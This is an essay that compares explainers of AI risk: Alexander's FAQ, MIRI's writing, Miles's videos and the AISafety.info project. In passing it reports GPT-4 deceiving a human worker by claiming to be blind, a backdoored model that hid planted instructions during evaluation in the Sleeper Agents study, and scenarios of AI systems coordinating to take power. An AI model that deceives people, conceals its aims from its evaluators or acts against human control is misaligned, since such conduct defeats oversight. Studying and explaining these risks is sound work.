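Alexander ran that experiment, reported in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, because he was writing a persuasive essay and wanted to know whether the existing ones were better. He assigned each reader one of five texts based on the last digit of their birth date: a draft of the FAQ, three other essays on AI risk, and a placebo by the physicist Sean Carroll about whether we live in a simulation. He removed the authors' names. About 70% of readers finished their text, and 67% had no idea who had written it.

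Concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. All four essays did better than the placebo and did not differ significantly from one another. About two-thirds of the effect remained when Alexander surveyed readers again a month later, although only 2,347 of the original 3,627 took part. Several readers said they especially liked the FAQ's question-and-answer format, and one wondered why it had not done better. The FAQ's readers were somewhat underrepresented among people whose concern rose by three points or more. Alexander suggested, half-heartedly, that people might as well send their friends the essay from the blog *Wait But Why*.

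In this experiment, the question format was not measurably more persuasive than continuous prose. Only about 2% of the readers had never heard of the debate, so this was a poor sample of newcomers. One commenter pointed out that people may have raised their ratings out of politeness to an author they liked. The experiment also did not measure whether readers of the FAQ became less likely to propose a sealed box or a set of rules, the subject of its section 5.

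### Two notes and a wish for something newer

Parts of the *Superintelligence FAQ* are out of date. Alexander wrote that no AI could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test, and that three organisations worked on the problem full-time. Some time after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, an unnamed editor added a note at the top calling the post several years out of date but "still a solid layman's introduction". The answer on whether it is too early to worry still includes the sentence about reading comprehension, followed by a second note listing things GPT-4 can do. Sections 4 and 5 have no notes, although language models affect those arguments most.

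Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, had once called the FAQ his "go-to" explanation. When asked in 2023 whether it still was, he said yes, for laypeople, but he wished there were a more up-to-date one. Ten months later, another reader asked whether one existed. When told that it did not, the reader called this a red flag, reasoning that perhaps nobody had written a better case because the case was weak.

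Raemon gave a more ordinary explanation, that people had made many similar things but none filled quite the same niche. He liked the FAQ largely for Alexander's prose, felt awkward about copying and altering it, and thought writing a new one from scratch took a lot of skill. He would have liked Alexander to do it. Another commenter suggested everybody was busy keeping up with events. Both explanations are plausible, and Raemon's matches Andreev's experience that plenty of people wanted good explanations but very few could write them.

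People still link to the page. LessWrong lists 43 posts and comments that do so, on its own site and its sister site, the Effective Altruism Forum. Of these, 14 are from 2023, seven from 2024, five from 2025 and one from May 2026. A few are counted twice because they were posted on both sites.

### MIRI's replacements

The closest thing to a successor is MIRI's *The Problem*, which appeared on MIRI's website in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August. The essay is organized under five numbered claims, such as "ASI [artificial superintelligence] is very likely to exhibit goal-oriented behavior". Rob Bensinger wrote most of it, with major contributions from Mitchell Howe, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reviewed it.

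In its long answer on agency, MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, because obstacles keep arising and only a system that keeps returning to its target will finish. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its tactics whenever an opponent interferes but always plays to win. The rest of the argument resembles Alexander's, with humans as one more obstacle. Stockfish shows that a system can pursue a goal relentlessly without human feelings. The dispute is over whether a system trained on many tasks will have any target as fixed as a chess program's.

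MIRI also moves away from the FAQ's concern that an AI will do exactly what its programmers said. *The Problem* treats it as a more basic danger that developers cannot give an AI any particular goal. They adjust a network until its behaviour scores well, and the network may end up with drives that merely correlated with good scores in training. MIRI therefore thinks developers are not even in a position to have a "be careful what you wish for" catastrophe. On this view, a better command would not help, and neither would most of the fixes in Alexander's section 5.

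On testing, MIRI cites evidence Alexander didn't have. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model with secret instructions and found that it could keep them hidden during evaluation. The result shows that tests can miss a hidden aim, but not that one will form by itself, because the researchers planted the instructions.

Readers criticised *The Problem* on several grounds. *A critique of MIRI's The Problem* objects that MIRI warns of "wrong goals" without explaining what makes them wrong or where they come from. MIRI says it is vague because nobody can predict the goals, and instrumental convergence makes nearly all of them dangerous. Alexander's cancer machine is easier to picture but also easier to dismiss, since a reader can reply that nobody would program it that way.

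Some AI safety researchers criticised one sentence in which MIRI claims that once AI can do something at all, it almost immediately becomes far better at it than any human. A defender of the essay conceded that this was hyperbole, since Go programs took about eight years to get that far and chess programs about forty. The critics thought the delay mattered because a few years with roughly human-level AI would give people time to study misbehaviour and get help with alignment research. Another defender answered that newcomers don't raise this objection, so a short introduction need not cover it. Someone else compared developing AI to a city raising a dragon, arguing that however slowly the dragon grows, the city's plan must work the first time the dragon is strong enough to burn the city down.

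Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. According to a library record, every chapter ends with a QR code leading to a website. The questions there follow the chapters, and the authors warn in *Resources for Introduction* that the pages "are not designed to be read end-to-end".

Many of MIRI's titles are recurring objections almost word for word. The answer to *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* opens with a one-line reply, "Passivity is in tension with usefulness", followed by the argument. MIRI writes that people who seem lazy will grab resources in a board game, and that most of them have never had the chance to win a billion dollars with little effort. MIRI also uses Alexander's contraception analogy, but more carefully. In a note to *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*,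 it concedes that many people do want children, but adds that this is not the same as caring about genetic fitness.

A newcomer without the book will find gaps, because each chapter's page begins with a list of questions it leaves to the book. The Chapter 5 page leaves out the recurring objection about morality, which asks whether sufficiently intelligent AIs will discover that the right thing to do is help everyone flourish. The Chapter 11 page leaves out "Can't we just direct AI to solve the problem for us?" A separate discussion, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, returns to that plan but refers readers to pages 188–192 for the main argument and adds a secondary one, that humans could not tell which of the AI's solutions were right.

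A review in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, praised the book's prose and mentioned the "extensive online resources to address objections", but found the central thesis unproven. The review names three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. More answers to "why not just…" would not settle these. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's current blog, commenters discussing the book repeated the old exchange. One insisted that computers always follow their software, and another replied that the chess engine Stockfish does too and still beats Magnus Carlsen.

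### Aguirre's short answer

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI development, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) for preventing anyone from building AGI. The essay's website estimates a reading time of two to three hours, but an interactive companion site lets a reader open a single question. Its page on the off switch, *Couldn't we just turn AGI off*, has three short paragraphs under his name. It takes under a minute to read, so it suits a person with one objection better than Alexander's chain does. But it gives only one sentence to the claim that any highly competent agent will want power, with no follow-up for a reader who doubts it.

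### Who chose the questions and who can change the answers

| Resource | Who chose the questions | Who controls the text | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence FAQ* | Alexander, drawing on Bostrom's book | Alexander, though an editor has added notes | Comment on LessWrong |
| *The Problem* | MIRI staff, who chose claims instead of questions | MIRI | Comment on LessWrong |
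| MIRI's online resources for the book | MIRI's communications team, around the book's chapters | MIRI | Submit a question |
| Aguirre's question page | Aguirre | Aguirre | Email the Future of Life Institute about the essay |

In all four cases, the people who answer the objections also choose which ones to include. That keeps the voice consistent, but it also lets an author leave out a question that is awkward to answer. One reader asked Alexander to add a seventh section to his FAQ on why very smart people in high places say there is no problem, but the text still ends at section 6. *The Problem* also still contains the sentence that its own defender called hyperbolic, although he said the criticism had further convinced him that it needed rewriting.

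Yudkowsky and Soares invite questions that their site has missed, but MIRI writes the replies. Newcomers have to look elsewhere for opposing views. *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, links to the book's online resources and *The Problem*, and lists critiques of the book directly beneath them.

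## How do explainer videos answer the same objections?

MIRI's online answers only help newcomers who are willing to read. Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, thinks most ideas spread in less respectable ways. In *AI Safety and Solutions*, a 2021 interview with Spencer Greenberg, host of the Clearer Thinking podcast, Miles said people often learn an idea from a video or summary and then credit the book, because the book has more status. He concluded that researchers underrate video, and that anyone who uses it must be willing to "take a bit of a status hit".

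### Robert Miles and "Why Not Just"

Miles became known through Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science, where he discussed topics such as an AI with a stop button. He later started his own channel. Each of its "Why Not Just" videos responds to one idea that newcomers suggest, and two of them cover the recurring objections missing from Alexander's FAQ.

In *Why Not Just: Raise AI Like Kids?* (2017), Miles answers that children are born with brains that evolved to pick up language and values from the people around them, and that an AI will lack that machinery unless somebody builds it. This argument is weaker now that language models learn from human writing, but Alexander's point that an AI can understand human values without caring about them still applies.

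The other video, *Why Not Just: Think of AGI Like a Corporation?* (2018), is a longer and more careful argument.

### "We already control corporations, so why not AI?"

Large companies have different goals from the people around them, yet most societies live with them and benefit from them. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations sociopaths that have done great damage but have also been a great force for good, and it predicts that sentient machines will be less of a nightmare than people fear.

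Miles says that people who compare corporations to superintelligence fall into three groups. Some conclude that corporations are a threat and need much tighter control. Others conclude that misaligned superintelligence can't be so bad, since corporations have made people richer. A third group thinks that people keep corporations in check fairly well and could learn from this how to control AI. Miles leaves the first two groups to argue with each other and answers the third.

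He grants that a corporation more or less has agency, though its stated goals may not be its real ones. He also grants that it has general intelligence, because it consists of people. But he thinks it is superintelligent only in some respects.

A corporation does best when it can divide up the work. SpaceX designs better rockets than any single engineer could, because it employs specialists in engines, aerodynamics and structures. This makes the company good at more things than any one person, but no better at each of them than its specialists. Some work can't be divided. A company that had to win at the video game StarCraft would hire the best players and then play about as well as they do. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a large crowd cooperating over the internet.

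A company can also ask many people for ideas and choose the best one. Miles built a toy model to see how much this helps. Each person's idea gets a score from a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the team keeps the highest score. He ran the simulation a hundred million times and reported an average best score of 107 for two people, about 125 for a hundred and about 135 for a thousand.

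Those averages do not fit his assumptions. With a standard deviation of 20, the average best idea should score about 111 from two people, 150 from a hundred and 165 from a thousand. His figures would fit a standard deviation of about 10. His conclusion still holds, because the returns diminish either way. The first hundred people add 50 points and the next nine hundred add only 15. Miles left seven billion people as an exercise, and the answer on his stated assumptions is about 228.

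Miles thinks even this is too generous to corporations. People in the same company tend to have similar ideas, so extra people add less than the model assumes. Somebody also has to recognise the best idea. He gives the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol and commentators at first took for a mistake. A company playing Go would probably have rejected that move if an employee had suggested it, so its strategy can only be as good as its decision-makers' judgment.

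His last point, about speed, bears most directly on control. Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work a system finishes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to respond to any one thing. Mailing a disk full of data has high throughput but also high latency, and he thinks companies are similar. They do enormous amounts of work but react slowly, often more slowly than a single person. That slowness sometimes lets governments, which are also slow, keep up with them. A superintelligent AI could have both high throughput and fast reactions.

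Miles ended by promising a second video on whether corporations are misaligned. It does not seem to have appeared, so he never discussed the laws, audits and fines that most people have in mind when they say we control companies.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* fills part of this gap by adding that corporations are not "efficient". An efficient agent is one whose choices an outsider cannot systematically improve on, just as an amateur cannot improve on a top chess program's moves. Outsiders can often see a better strategy than the one a corporation is following, and its share price often falls as soon as it does something stupid. Arbital also notes that very few companies run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on the company's future, possibly because the results embarrass overconfident managers. This matters for control because regulators, rivals and journalists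 can anticipate and use a corporation's mistakes, but could not count on an efficient AI to make any.

The second part of Arbital's answer is about motives. Even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to some things, however profitable. An executive who fears prison may also pass up a profitable crime. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the company would get most of the benefit, while the people who arranged it would take most of the legal risk. Corporations also have to deal with governments, trading partners, the public and other corporations of the same size, all made up of people who think at the same speed.

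The two answers largely overlap. Both use the Kasparov game, and both say that companies excel at work that many people can do in parallel but do not out-think their best people on strategy. Miles is better on speed, where Arbital mostly says that companies have no advantage over their employees. Arbital is better on why control works, because it explains that the law can threaten the individuals inside a company. Arbital is also harsher, treating the slogan "corporations are superintelligences!" as a fallacy and saying that using the analogy to call corporations the real danger is "derailing". Miles treats the comparison as a reasonable thing to wonder about, which is probably better for someone who has just thought of it.

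Arbital's case also rests on more assumptions, because several of its differences between a corporation and an AI depend on there being a single AI that improves itself quickly and gets far ahead of its competitors. If many AI systems of similar ability compete instead, they might restrain one another as companies do. But competition would not replace another check on companies, which is that human employees might refuse to carry out a plan.

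The question-and-answer site AISafety.info gives a shorter version of the answer in *Are corporations superintelligent?*, which uses Bostrom's distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Corporations come closest to the collective kind. They can sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity. A reader of the LessWrong copy was unconvinced, arguing that clever enough organisation could make many ordinary minds work as one greater mind. Neither the entry nor the reader offered evidence about how much organisation can achieve.

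### Rational Animations and the newer channels

*Introducing Rational Animations*, written under the pseudonym Writer (2021), announced a channel of animated videos about rationality and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Many of the videos are shorter, clearer versions of existing writing. *That Alien Message* animates a story by Yudkowsky in which people discover that their world is a simulation and outwit the much slower beings who run it. The video answers the objection "why not keep an AI in a sealed computer?" by showing the situation from inside the computer. This makes the idea easy to imagine, but it gives no reason to think that a real AI would have so large an advantage.

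The most successful recent videos tell a longer story about the future. AI in Context, a channel run by 80,000 Hours, made its first full video about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development runs out of control within a few years. The video had passed six million views by the time the channel released its next one. Drew Spartz's channel, AI Species, has also covered the scenario. These videos can persuade viewers that there is a problem, but an older Miles video may better explain why nobody can just write better rules. Doom Debates, where Liron Shapira argues with guests who disagree with him, answers more objections, but viewers have to find the relevant part of a long conversation.

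### How creators choose topics and show their sources

Miles opens the corporation video by saying that he sometimes sees people make this argument. He has also worked from academic papers, including a series on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and *10 Reasons to Ignore AI Safety* adapts a list by Stuart Russell. Viewers' questions became another source, and he built a bot called Stampy to collect them from the comments.

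Miles told Clearer Thinking that he only makes a video if he thinks it can be the best one on its subject, because he sees no reason to make one if he would recommend somebody else's. He sometimes discards unfinished videos, and he says he runs the channel "pretty poorly". He can work this way because Patreon donations and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund mean he does not need advertising income. But this approach can leave an objection unanswered for years, as has happened with the unfinished corporation argument.

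Explainer videos give viewers less help checking claims than web pages do. In the corporation video's narration, Miles doesn't name any book or paper behind the argument. Creators can put references in the description under a video. Writer said he would link to any article he adapted or credit its author, and would probably credit quotations on screen. He also planned to post scripts or companion articles on forums.

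Videos are also harder to search. For this reason, a LessWrong member who shared the corporation video pasted in YouTube's automatic transcript, which rendered "Lee Sedol" as "Lisa doll". The page now also has a cleaner transcript.

### When a video goes out of date

Alexander's editor could add a note to the middle of the *Superintelligence FAQ*, but YouTube does not let a creator replace a published video with a corrected one. The creator can trim the video, change its description, pin a comment or publish a new video, but someone who only watches the old one may never see the correction.

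The corporation video shows how quickly this can become a problem. Miles chose StarCraft as a game in which people still beat AI, but in January 2019 Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professional players. The example still works for comparing a company with its best employee, though its claim about AI is now false. Miles also assumed, for simplicity, that corporations do not use AI. That was reasonable in 2018, but today it leaves out much of what a viewer might want to ask about.

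Miles has mostly responded to new developments by making new videos. In *AI Ruined My Year* (2024), he covered events since his previous video, including a test in which GPT-4 told a human worker that it was blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. This keeps regular viewers up to date, but the older videos still give the old answers.

### Sending viewers to LessWrong

People who finish a video may want to read more or ask a question, and creators have disagreed about where to send them. When Writer launched Rational Animations, he promised never to tell viewers to join LessWrong because he feared newcomers would ruin it. Two years later, he reconsidered in *Should Rational Animations invite viewers to read content on LessWrong?* (2023). Open Philanthropy, one of the channel's funders, had discussed with him whether viewers needed an easy way to fall into an "intellectual rabbit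 hole", and LessWrong already hosted much of the source material.

Writer thought it about 70% likely that the site's moderation was strong enough to handle the new users. He expected between 100 and 1,000 new accounts for every million views, and a prediction market's estimate was 679 if he promoted the site aggressively. LessWrong was then getting between 20 and 100 new users a day. He calculated that a video with 200,000 views on its first day would add roughly 136 that day, and far fewer after the first week.

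The moderators were cautious. They checked every first post or comment by hand, so each new user added to their work, and they had just spent three or four weeks reducing that work. One worried that YouTube does not select for people who read a lot. Another expected a flood of newcomers to LessWrong eventually but did not think the site was ready. A third was open to experiments and thought the site might be well placed to offer introductory material on alignment.

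Other members proposed compromises. One suggested putting links to relevant articles in the video description, reasoning that people who read descriptions are the sort LessWrong wants. Another suggested inviting only the viewers of a long, mathematical video with low production values. Writer liked that idea, but he postponed any experiment and promised to consult the forum again before running one. In the meantime, he planned to link to the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, whose readings include some LessWrong posts.

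Everyone in this discussion was trying to predict how many viewers would join, and nobody had data on how many viewers of earlier videos had gone on to read anything.

### What a minute of viewing costs

Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, made the first public attempt to compare the channels. They estimated the total minutes people spent watching each one, multiplied that by ratings of the audience, how well the message came across, and how far the evaluator agreed with it, then divided by the cost. When a creator did not supply figures, they assumed that viewers watched a third of each video. Costs included the creators' time, even when it was unpaid.

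By this measure, good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Austin compared this with simpler ways of buying attention. Paying people the global average wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement about 8, before any adjustment for quality.

Michael Dickens, a commenter, thought that the first minute somebody watches matters far more than the hundredth, so he recalculated the results as views per dollar:

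| Channel | Estimated cost | Views per dollar (Dickens) |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | $126,000 | 36 |
| AI Species | $200,000 | 35 |
| Robert Miles | $1 million | 7 |
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | 5 |

Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips, which Abramovitch and Austin had ranked low, came first in views per dollar, with 217. Abramovitch replied by asking when anybody had ever acted because of a one-minute video.

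Trazzi also objected to his own score. He calculated that the estimate of his viewing time was about ten times too low, and that correcting it along with his costs raised his score from 18 to 389. He added that viewers watch about 12% of his most popular podcasts, far less than the assumed one-third.

The estimate for Miles also changed a great deal under scrutiny. Abramovitch and Austin had estimated his cost at $1 million and his viewing time at 31.6 million minutes, or about 32 minutes per dollar. Miles commented that his own channel had 46.4 million minutes, his Computerphile videos added roughly another 97 million, and his grants came to about $300,000, which gives about 479 minutes per dollar. Austin answered that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up, which would lower the result to about 144. All three figures are for the same person's videos, so small differences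 between channels in the ranking mean very little.

The ratings were even more subjective. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a 12, where 1 represents a person picked at random from the whole world, and gave Rational Animations a 4. This was partly because he had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and every one of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. But Abramovitch explained in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy that he met about 46 of the 50 at Mox, a San Francisco venue, or at a local social event, and that the other four already worked in AI safety. The answers are good evidence that Miles has reached people who later joined the field, but not much evidence about ordinary viewers.

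The authors also had an interest in the result. Austin works for Manifund, which funds AI safety videos, and he wrote in its newsletter that it might fund more, perhaps through a fellowship for creators at Mox. Mox has since advertised a three-month paid fellowship for twenty creators, citing a return of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar.

### Do the videos change minds?

One commenter compared measuring viewer-minutes to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out without counting the malaria cases it prevents. Viewers' actions are easier to count when a video asks for something specific. Trazzi reported that a Siliconversations video devoted to persuading viewers to email their political representatives led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or 2.5%. A collaboration between Rational Animations and the campaign group ControlAI led to far fewer emails, though Rational Animations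 is a much bigger channel. This suggests that a direct request matters more than audience size, but an email does not show that its sender understood the argument.

The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which mostly places articles in newspapers and magazines, reported in the same comments that 22% of people surveyed changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing the organisation's work, and that the change persisted. The organisation has tested some YouTube videos with the same method, but the 22% is an average over all its work. The figure also deserves some caution because the organisation was assessing itself.

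Martin Percy, who makes interactive videos, pointed out that YouTube does not measure what viewers learn. At the start and end of his AI workshop, he asks participants how important the AI revolution is. The share who compare it to the evolution of humans rises from about 10% to about 40%. He reported no comparison group and no follow-up, and people who have just finished a workshop may give the answer they think the presenter wants.

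80,000 Hours has guessed that an hour watching its videos is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour reading its website. No controlled study of Miles's videos or Rational Animations appears to exist, and none of the surveys above measured whether viewers stopped proposing the fixes the videos discuss.

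## How does AISafety.info choose, write and revise its answers?

People ask far more questions under Robert Miles's videos than he could answer. Stampy, the bot he built to collect them, grew into a volunteer project that tries to write one good answer to each question and whose public site is AISafety.info. The name Stampy comes from a Computerphile video in which Miles imagined a machine whose only goal is to collect postage stamps, and which ends up turning the world into them.

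Alexander, MIRI and Aguirre each decided which objections to answer, whereas Miles's project lets outsiders ask the questions and draft the answers. That could solve two problems that held back earlier efforts, because nobody has to guess what newcomers wonder about, and writers get a particular question to answer, which Yuan lacked on Arbital.

### From a bot to a website

The volunteers did much of their work on Miles's Discord server, a group chat for people who follow his channel. In 2023, AISafety.info announced its first paid posts in *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*. A reader asked whether two recent contests for AI safety writing had inspired the fellowship. A team member said no, adding that the contests had no clear outlet for what people wrote, whereas the volunteers had been building a platform for three years. That puts the start at about 2020.

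In late 2022 the public knew the site as Stampy. Some people warned that this would not seem serious enough to serious readers, so the team gave the same site a more professional design, named it Alignment.Wiki, and expected to move again to aisafety.info. The site later moved there, and the team kept a playful version at stampy.ai.

The team thought most FAQs are either too long for readers to find their question or too short to answer it. Their site showed a few example questions, and clicking one opened its answer with related questions underneath. Alexander's numbered headings do something similar, but in an order he fixed. The site's search box looked for questions with a similar meaning, so readers did not have to guess a title's exact wording.

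### Where the questions come from

The questions first came from video comments, and later from the site's search box as well. If none of the suggested entries fits, a reader can click "I'm asking something else" and request an answer. The request goes into a table of incoming questions in Coda, the online database the team uses to run the site. In its first round-up of new answers, in April 2023, AISafety.info invited "literally any question about AI safety no matter how basic or advanced" and promised that one of its paid writers would work on it.

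The team also looked for questions on forums. In June 2022, a LessWrong post titled *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread* invited extremely basic questions and told people they didn't need to search for an answer first. Later that year, Miles's team started similar monthly threads on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and asked readers to think very carefully before downvoting a question. In 2023, AISafety.info added a form for sending questions anonymously.

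Anyone who posted in these threads agreed that the team could reuse the text. The team asked people answering a question to link to any existing entry and to improve it if it fell short. It also suggested writing slightly more than the question required, so that the reply would help people with similar questions. This was a sensible response to the problem with Muehlhauser's FAQ, where the best reply to an objection stayed in the comments.

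The threads attracted recurring objections. In one from 2023, someone asked whether an algorithm could make an AGI completely submissive, so that it would not fight back when told to stop. They also attracted people with some background in the subject. In the first monthly thread, a participant "moderately familiar with the literature" asked why researchers focus on human values and ignore those of animals. The discussion turned to whether aligning an AI with one person would solve most of the problem of aligning it with everyone. Miles thought it would, because a single person is already a "barely coherent mess of conflicting wants and goals". The participant guessed that it would solve less than 20%.

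That argument is worthwhile, but we can learn little from it about what a newcomer would ask. The forums' readers had already found a place where people discuss AI risk, and the team does not seem to have published how often each question came in. YouTube commenters are probably closer to the public, though they too had chosen to watch a video about AI.

The threads also helped the team check existing entries. In AISafety.info's April 2023 thread, one person was struck by how little the people most worried about AI say about how it would destroy the world. Some replied that they kept quiet to avoid giving anybody ideas. One person posted a list of takeover methods from GPT-4. When somebody else suggested nanobots, a computational physicist called them a terrible method because nobody has invented them and designing them would take a lot of experimentation. Another participant guessed that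 if human scientists needed 50 years to build them, a superintelligence might need five years, six months or only a couple of days. A member of the site's team then asked for feedback on its own answer, "since this is a question a lot of people ask", and in particular for major gaps that the team could fill without helping anyone dangerous.

### From a question to an entry

Every question on the site has its own Google Doc, which has a space for the answer followed by three headings: "Alternative phrasings", "Related" and "Scratchpad". One draft, for people who think it is too early to work on AI safety, shows how the writers use these headings.

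Newcomers phrase this objection in many ways, and the editors listed two under "Alternative phrasings", including "Is it possible to work on aligning AGI without first building AGI?" This presumably helps the search box match differently worded questions to the right entry. The editors also kept a scratchpad link to an abandoned duplicate, in which the person asking points out that AIs are not as smart as rats, and noted that it might be worth incorporating. The draft begins with an instruction to merge it with a similar entry already on the site once the draft is ready. Editors therefore merge duplicates by hand, and two overlapping answers can exist until someone does so.

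The scratchpad also preserves an older version, in which a writer named Rory gives the reader two options: "work on AI safety early, or end up dead". Rory's case relied on the "sharp left turn", a hypothesis that an AI's abilities could extend to new situations while its alignment does not. In the newer version, the writers begin with the objection and attribute it to Yann LeCun, who compared worrying about AI safety now with worrying about turbojet engines in 1920. They then assume for the sake of argument that AGI is decades away, and give six reasons to start anyway. For example, engineers find it hard to add safety to a finished design, and experts can miss a flaw for a long time. Mathematicians overlooked a mistake in a published proof of the four colour theorem for years, and a correct proof took almost a century more.

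The newer version is much better for a sceptic, who can accept all six reasons without believing in a sharp left turn. The sharp left turn now appears only as a related question.

The usual path from question to published entry has five steps, according to AISafety.info's guide for a June 2023 writing event and its other instructions to writers:

1. A writer picks a question that nobody has finished, or proposes a new one on Discord, and leaves a comment in the Google Doc to claim it.
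2. The writer drafts an answer, usually a few paragraphs with links to outside sources.
3. Other contributors comment on the draft in the document or on Discord, where the writer can alert a group of volunteers who give feedback.
4. When the writer is highly confident in the draft, a reviewer checks it and decides whether it can go on the site.
5. Software copies the text from the Google Doc to Coda, and the site displays it.

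*Stampy UI*, the documentation for AISafety.info's code, explains that answers start in Google Docs so that visitors can suggest changes for the editors to review. A reader who sees a mistake can click the answer's edit button, which opens the document, and comment on the sentence at fault. An objection to Alexander's FAQ, by contrast, goes into a comment section below the whole page, and only Alexander or a site editor can act on it.

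The main author had the final say during a writing event, but the site's editors could change the text afterwards. Entries therefore don't have to stay in one person's voice, which makes them easier to revise than Arbital's best pages. It also makes the site unlikely to have the kind of prose that Raemon admired in Alexander's FAQ.

The June 2023 guide already allowed writers to use a language model for the first draft. They had to say so in a comment and take responsibility for any false statements the model made up. The team told them not to use a model unless they knew the subject well enough to notice such errors.

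### Which objections belong on the site?

A reader who was not part of the project created the grouping in *aisafety.info, the Table of Content*, though the site has since carried a copy. Under the heading "Not convinced? Explore the arguments", the reader listed several kinds of doubt. One, about whether superintelligence would be risky, includes the question of whether people could defeat a misaligned AI because there are so many of us. Another is for people whose philosophical beliefs seem to make the problem irrelevant. It includes the questions of why a religious person should worry and whether the concern is a case of Pascal's mugging, in which somebody demands action by pointing to a tiny chance of an enormous harm.

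The "Why not just?" questions form their own group, which includes the off switch, the sealed box and the comparison with companies. Because this group is separate from the doubts about risk, readers who already accept the danger can go directly to the proposed fixes, which is harder in a single FAQ. But some questions fit this division badly. "Why wouldn't it just do what it's programmed to do?" is among the doubts about risk, although the same thought is behind the proposal to give an AI rules.

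Another group, "Isn't the real concern…", is for people who think the site focuses on the wrong problem. AISafety.info's *What is this site about?* limits the subject to dangers that meet three conditions. The harm must be on the scale of human extinction, it must come from future AI that can outsmart people, and the AI must be acting in ways its designers and users did not intend. Smaller harms, present-day systems and deliberate misuse of AI are therefore not the site's main subject. According to the page, the editors want to inform readers about the risk without advocating any particular policy.

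The editors have revised this statement. In October 2024, it gave ChatGPT as an example of the present-day systems that AISafety.info did not focus on. The later version drops the example and adds that many smaller risks are also significant. Avoiding present-day systems is difficult in any case, because much of the evidence about misaligned AI now comes from them. MIRI's answer about obedient AIs, for instance, depends on what Claude Opus 4 did in tests.

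### Does the site show all the major positions?

The editors say the content should reflect the views of AI safety researchers in general. They say these researchers often disagree substantially, in which case the site tries to "represent all of the major positions". The 2024 wording required it only to "mention" them.

The entry on companies, AISafety.info's *Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways*, is a fair test because it covers a dispute between people who have thought about it for years. It begins with a household robot that is supposed to put a knife in the dishwasher but stabs its owner instead. The family can sue the manufacturer and buy another brand next time, so manufacturers have a reason to make safer robots. The economist Robin Hanson argues that competition and legal liability will limit the harm from AI in this way, as they already do with companies.

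The writers reply that this works only while AI systems stay within the legal order, since nobody can switch to a rival product once the first one has dismantled the military and the courts. Hanson does not expect such a coup because he thinks progress will come from many small advances spread among many developers. If it comes instead from a few big advances at irregular intervals, whoever makes one might get decisively ahead. The writers trace much of the disagreement to different views of how well the history of farming and industry predicts the course of AI.

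They then turn to Paul Christiano, who has described how AI systems could take power even if progress is smooth, by reaching a point where they can coordinate against people. Critics have questioned whether this is realistic, given past experience of agency failures, in which someone acting on another's behalf serves their own interests instead. The entry covers that debate in one clause and includes neither side's arguments.

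The entry easily meets the older standard. It names Hanson, gives his reason for not worrying, and identifies the question the dispute depends on. It falls somewhat short of the newer standard, because it opens with Hanson's view and the rest of the page is largely a reply to it. The writers conclude that "for these reasons" AI might become much more powerful than corporations "very quickly", although they included Christiano's scenario to cover the case of smooth progress. Readers would learn that Hanson disagrees, but would have to follow the links to find out how he might answer Christiano.

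The policy also covers only disagreement among AI safety researchers. The machine learning researchers in Field's survey who thought AGI too distant to worry about are mostly outside that group, so the site treats their view as an objection to answer. That is reasonable for a site with this purpose, but a newcomer who reads "all of the major positions" could easily think the phrase includes their view.

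### Who writes the answers

Anyone could volunteer, and in 2023 the project also began paying people through distillation fellowships. Distillation means rewriting existing research or debate in a shorter, clearer form for people who have not read it. Between fellowships, the team held writing events with small prizes.

| Event in 2023 | Dates | Pay or prizes |
|---|---|---|
| First fellowship | About March to June | $2,500 a month each for up to five people |
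| Write-a-thon, with the research group Apart Research | 16–18 June | $2,200 in total |
| Second fellowship | 3 July to 2 October | $2,500 a month each for at least five people |
| Writing and editing hackathon | 25–28 August | $2,200 in total |
| Distillation hackathon | 6–9 October | $2,200 in total |

The fellowships were full-time, so the pay came to about $14 an hour for a 40-hour week. The team chose fellows mainly for their past contributions. For the first round, applicants wrote or improved entries for several weeks and gave each other feedback. Contributors could reward helpful feedback with a stamp reaction on Discord, which counted toward selection. For the second round, AISafety.info used the June write-a-thon as the main test and asked applicants to rank the people they would most like to work with. People who had helped others could apply without having written an entry.

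A contributor to AISafety.info could finish one short answer in a weekend, get comments from others on the same day and perhaps win $100. Arbital had offered its writers almost nothing like this. Paying people also gave AISafety.info several months of steady editing, which volunteers rarely provide.

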